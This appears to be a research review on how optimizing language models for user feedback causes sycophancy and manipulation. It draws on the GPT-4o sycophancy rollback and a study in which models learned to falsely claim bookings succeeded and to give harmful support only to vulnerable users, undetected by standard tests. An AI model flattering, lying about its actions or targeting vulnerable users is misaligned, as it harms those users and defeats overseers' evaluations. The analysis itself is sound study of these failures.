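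Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for Bradley-Terry scores. An answer that scores 0.25 lower than another would lose about 56% of comparisons with it, since $\sigma(0.25) \approx 0.56$. That decline is noticeable but moderate, and it fits poorly with the claim in the paper's summary that hearts increased "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

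The trained models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The models also learned to end conversations. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's messages were unclear.

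Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many questions at the end of their messages. Some of the dropped questions were probably empty offers of further help, but others had a purpose. When a user was having a bad day, the original version asked what was on their mind. The higher-scoring answer gave reassurance and a list of resources instead. As with annotators' comparisons, the reward favours a response that feels complete over one that invites the user to say more.

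Chai's labels would have had the opposite effect on goodbyes. If a conversation ends after a warm farewell, a reward model trained on continuation learns to score the farewell low, while one trained on hearts learns to score it high. Neither signal shows whether the person got what they wanted from the conversation.

Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. This should discourage the model from saying goodbye in the middle of a conversation, but they didn't test it. Instead, they tried several weights and preferred a moderate one.

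### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known failure attributed to user feedback happened in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the assistant's main model, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

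According to this post-mortem, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

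OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch found no major problem, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results and released the update.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that the new reward used. If people click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained to get thumbs-up clicks will flatter them and then do well in the test.

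OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday, 27 April, and began to restore the previous version the next day. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes to let volunteers try a model early. An earlier post from the same week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would put more weight on long-term satisfaction, which resembles the later ratings in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop. Neither post reports the results of these plans.

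The case can't show that thumbs-up data makes models sycophantic, though it is often cited as proof. Even three changes, to feedback, memory and data, give $2^3 = 8$ possible combinations, and the public account compares only two, the old model with none of the changes and the new one with all of them. The thumbs data may have caused most of the problem on its own, or only because another change had weakened the primary reward. The model might also have become sycophantic without it.

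OpenAI could have distinguished between these explanations by training the same model with and without the thumbs signal and measuring sycophancy in both, but neither post reports such a comparison. The company had more information than anyone outside it, so its judgement deserves some weight, but it made that judgement within a week of the rollback and called it an early assessment.

### Why feedback can favour agreement

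Other evidence makes OpenAI's explanation plausible. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including an analysis of the comparisons that Anthropic collected from workers in live conversations. Agreement with the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Another reviewed study, of 17 models, found that alignment training made sycophancy worse, while larger scale and training to reason made models more resistant. Sycophancy can therefore come from paid workers' judgments as well as from thumbs-up clicks.

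*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that training on a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are more common among a model's highest-scoring answers than among its answers in general. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers go along with a user's mistaken belief, but 60% of its highest-scoring answers do. Training towards the highest-scoring answers then increases agreement, even though most of the model's original answers corrected the user. If sycophantic answers are less common among the highest-scoring answers than in general, the same training reduces sycophancy. A developer could check this before training by sampling answers and looking at the highest-scoring ones.

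The theory explains how such a failure could happen, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the rewards to check whether it happened in April 2025. The paper notes that accounts of deployed systems do not settle what the mechanism is. *Position* (2026) argues that developers should optimize models for people's well-being. It treats the rollback as a sign that sycophancy from short-term approval is not a rare edge case, but one incident is weak evidence of how often such sycophancy occurs.

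### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a controlled experiment, which the GPT-4o case lacks, but with simulated users. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with safety training. The users talked to the model and rated its answers, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

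In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again, and gave good ratings if it supported the idea. The model learned to encourage these users within a few rounds of training.

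Most real users wouldn't reward harmful advice, so the researchers made only some of the therapy users vulnerable. The conversations contained hints about each user's character, such as being gullible or relying heavily on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users rewarded harmful support, the model learned to recognize them and give them that support, while it gave the others sensible advice. It still did so when the text didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

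Averages can hide this. If 2% of users are vulnerable and a model gives harmful advice to all of them but nobody else, 98% of its conversations look fine. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users and found no difference from the original. An A/B test like OpenAI's might even favour such a model, since the vulnerable users give it better ratings and the others notice nothing.

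Two remedies helped only partly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up three quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage the user from booking, and the filter often missed this.

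The experiment shows that the feedback caused the behaviour, because the same model treated two kinds of users differently according to what each kind rewarded. It doesn't show how many real people would give such ratings. Models played the users, and their instructions made some of them reward harmful answers. The researchers concede that another of their settings, in which users enjoy a harmful choice and then rate the assistant more highly, is unrealistic. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. Still, some real feedback does reward harm, since logs of real conversations contain praise for going along with improper requests.

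A milder form of the same process occurred with real users in Han and colleagues' work, where models learned to say goodbye because users had given hearts to messages that did. Meta could detect that habit by counting how often a word appeared. Advice that changes with the user's vulnerability is harder to detect. Williams and colleagues conclude that developers may have to inspect answers to the kinds of users and requests that appeared in training. That requires access to the training conversations, which outside evaluators usually don't have.
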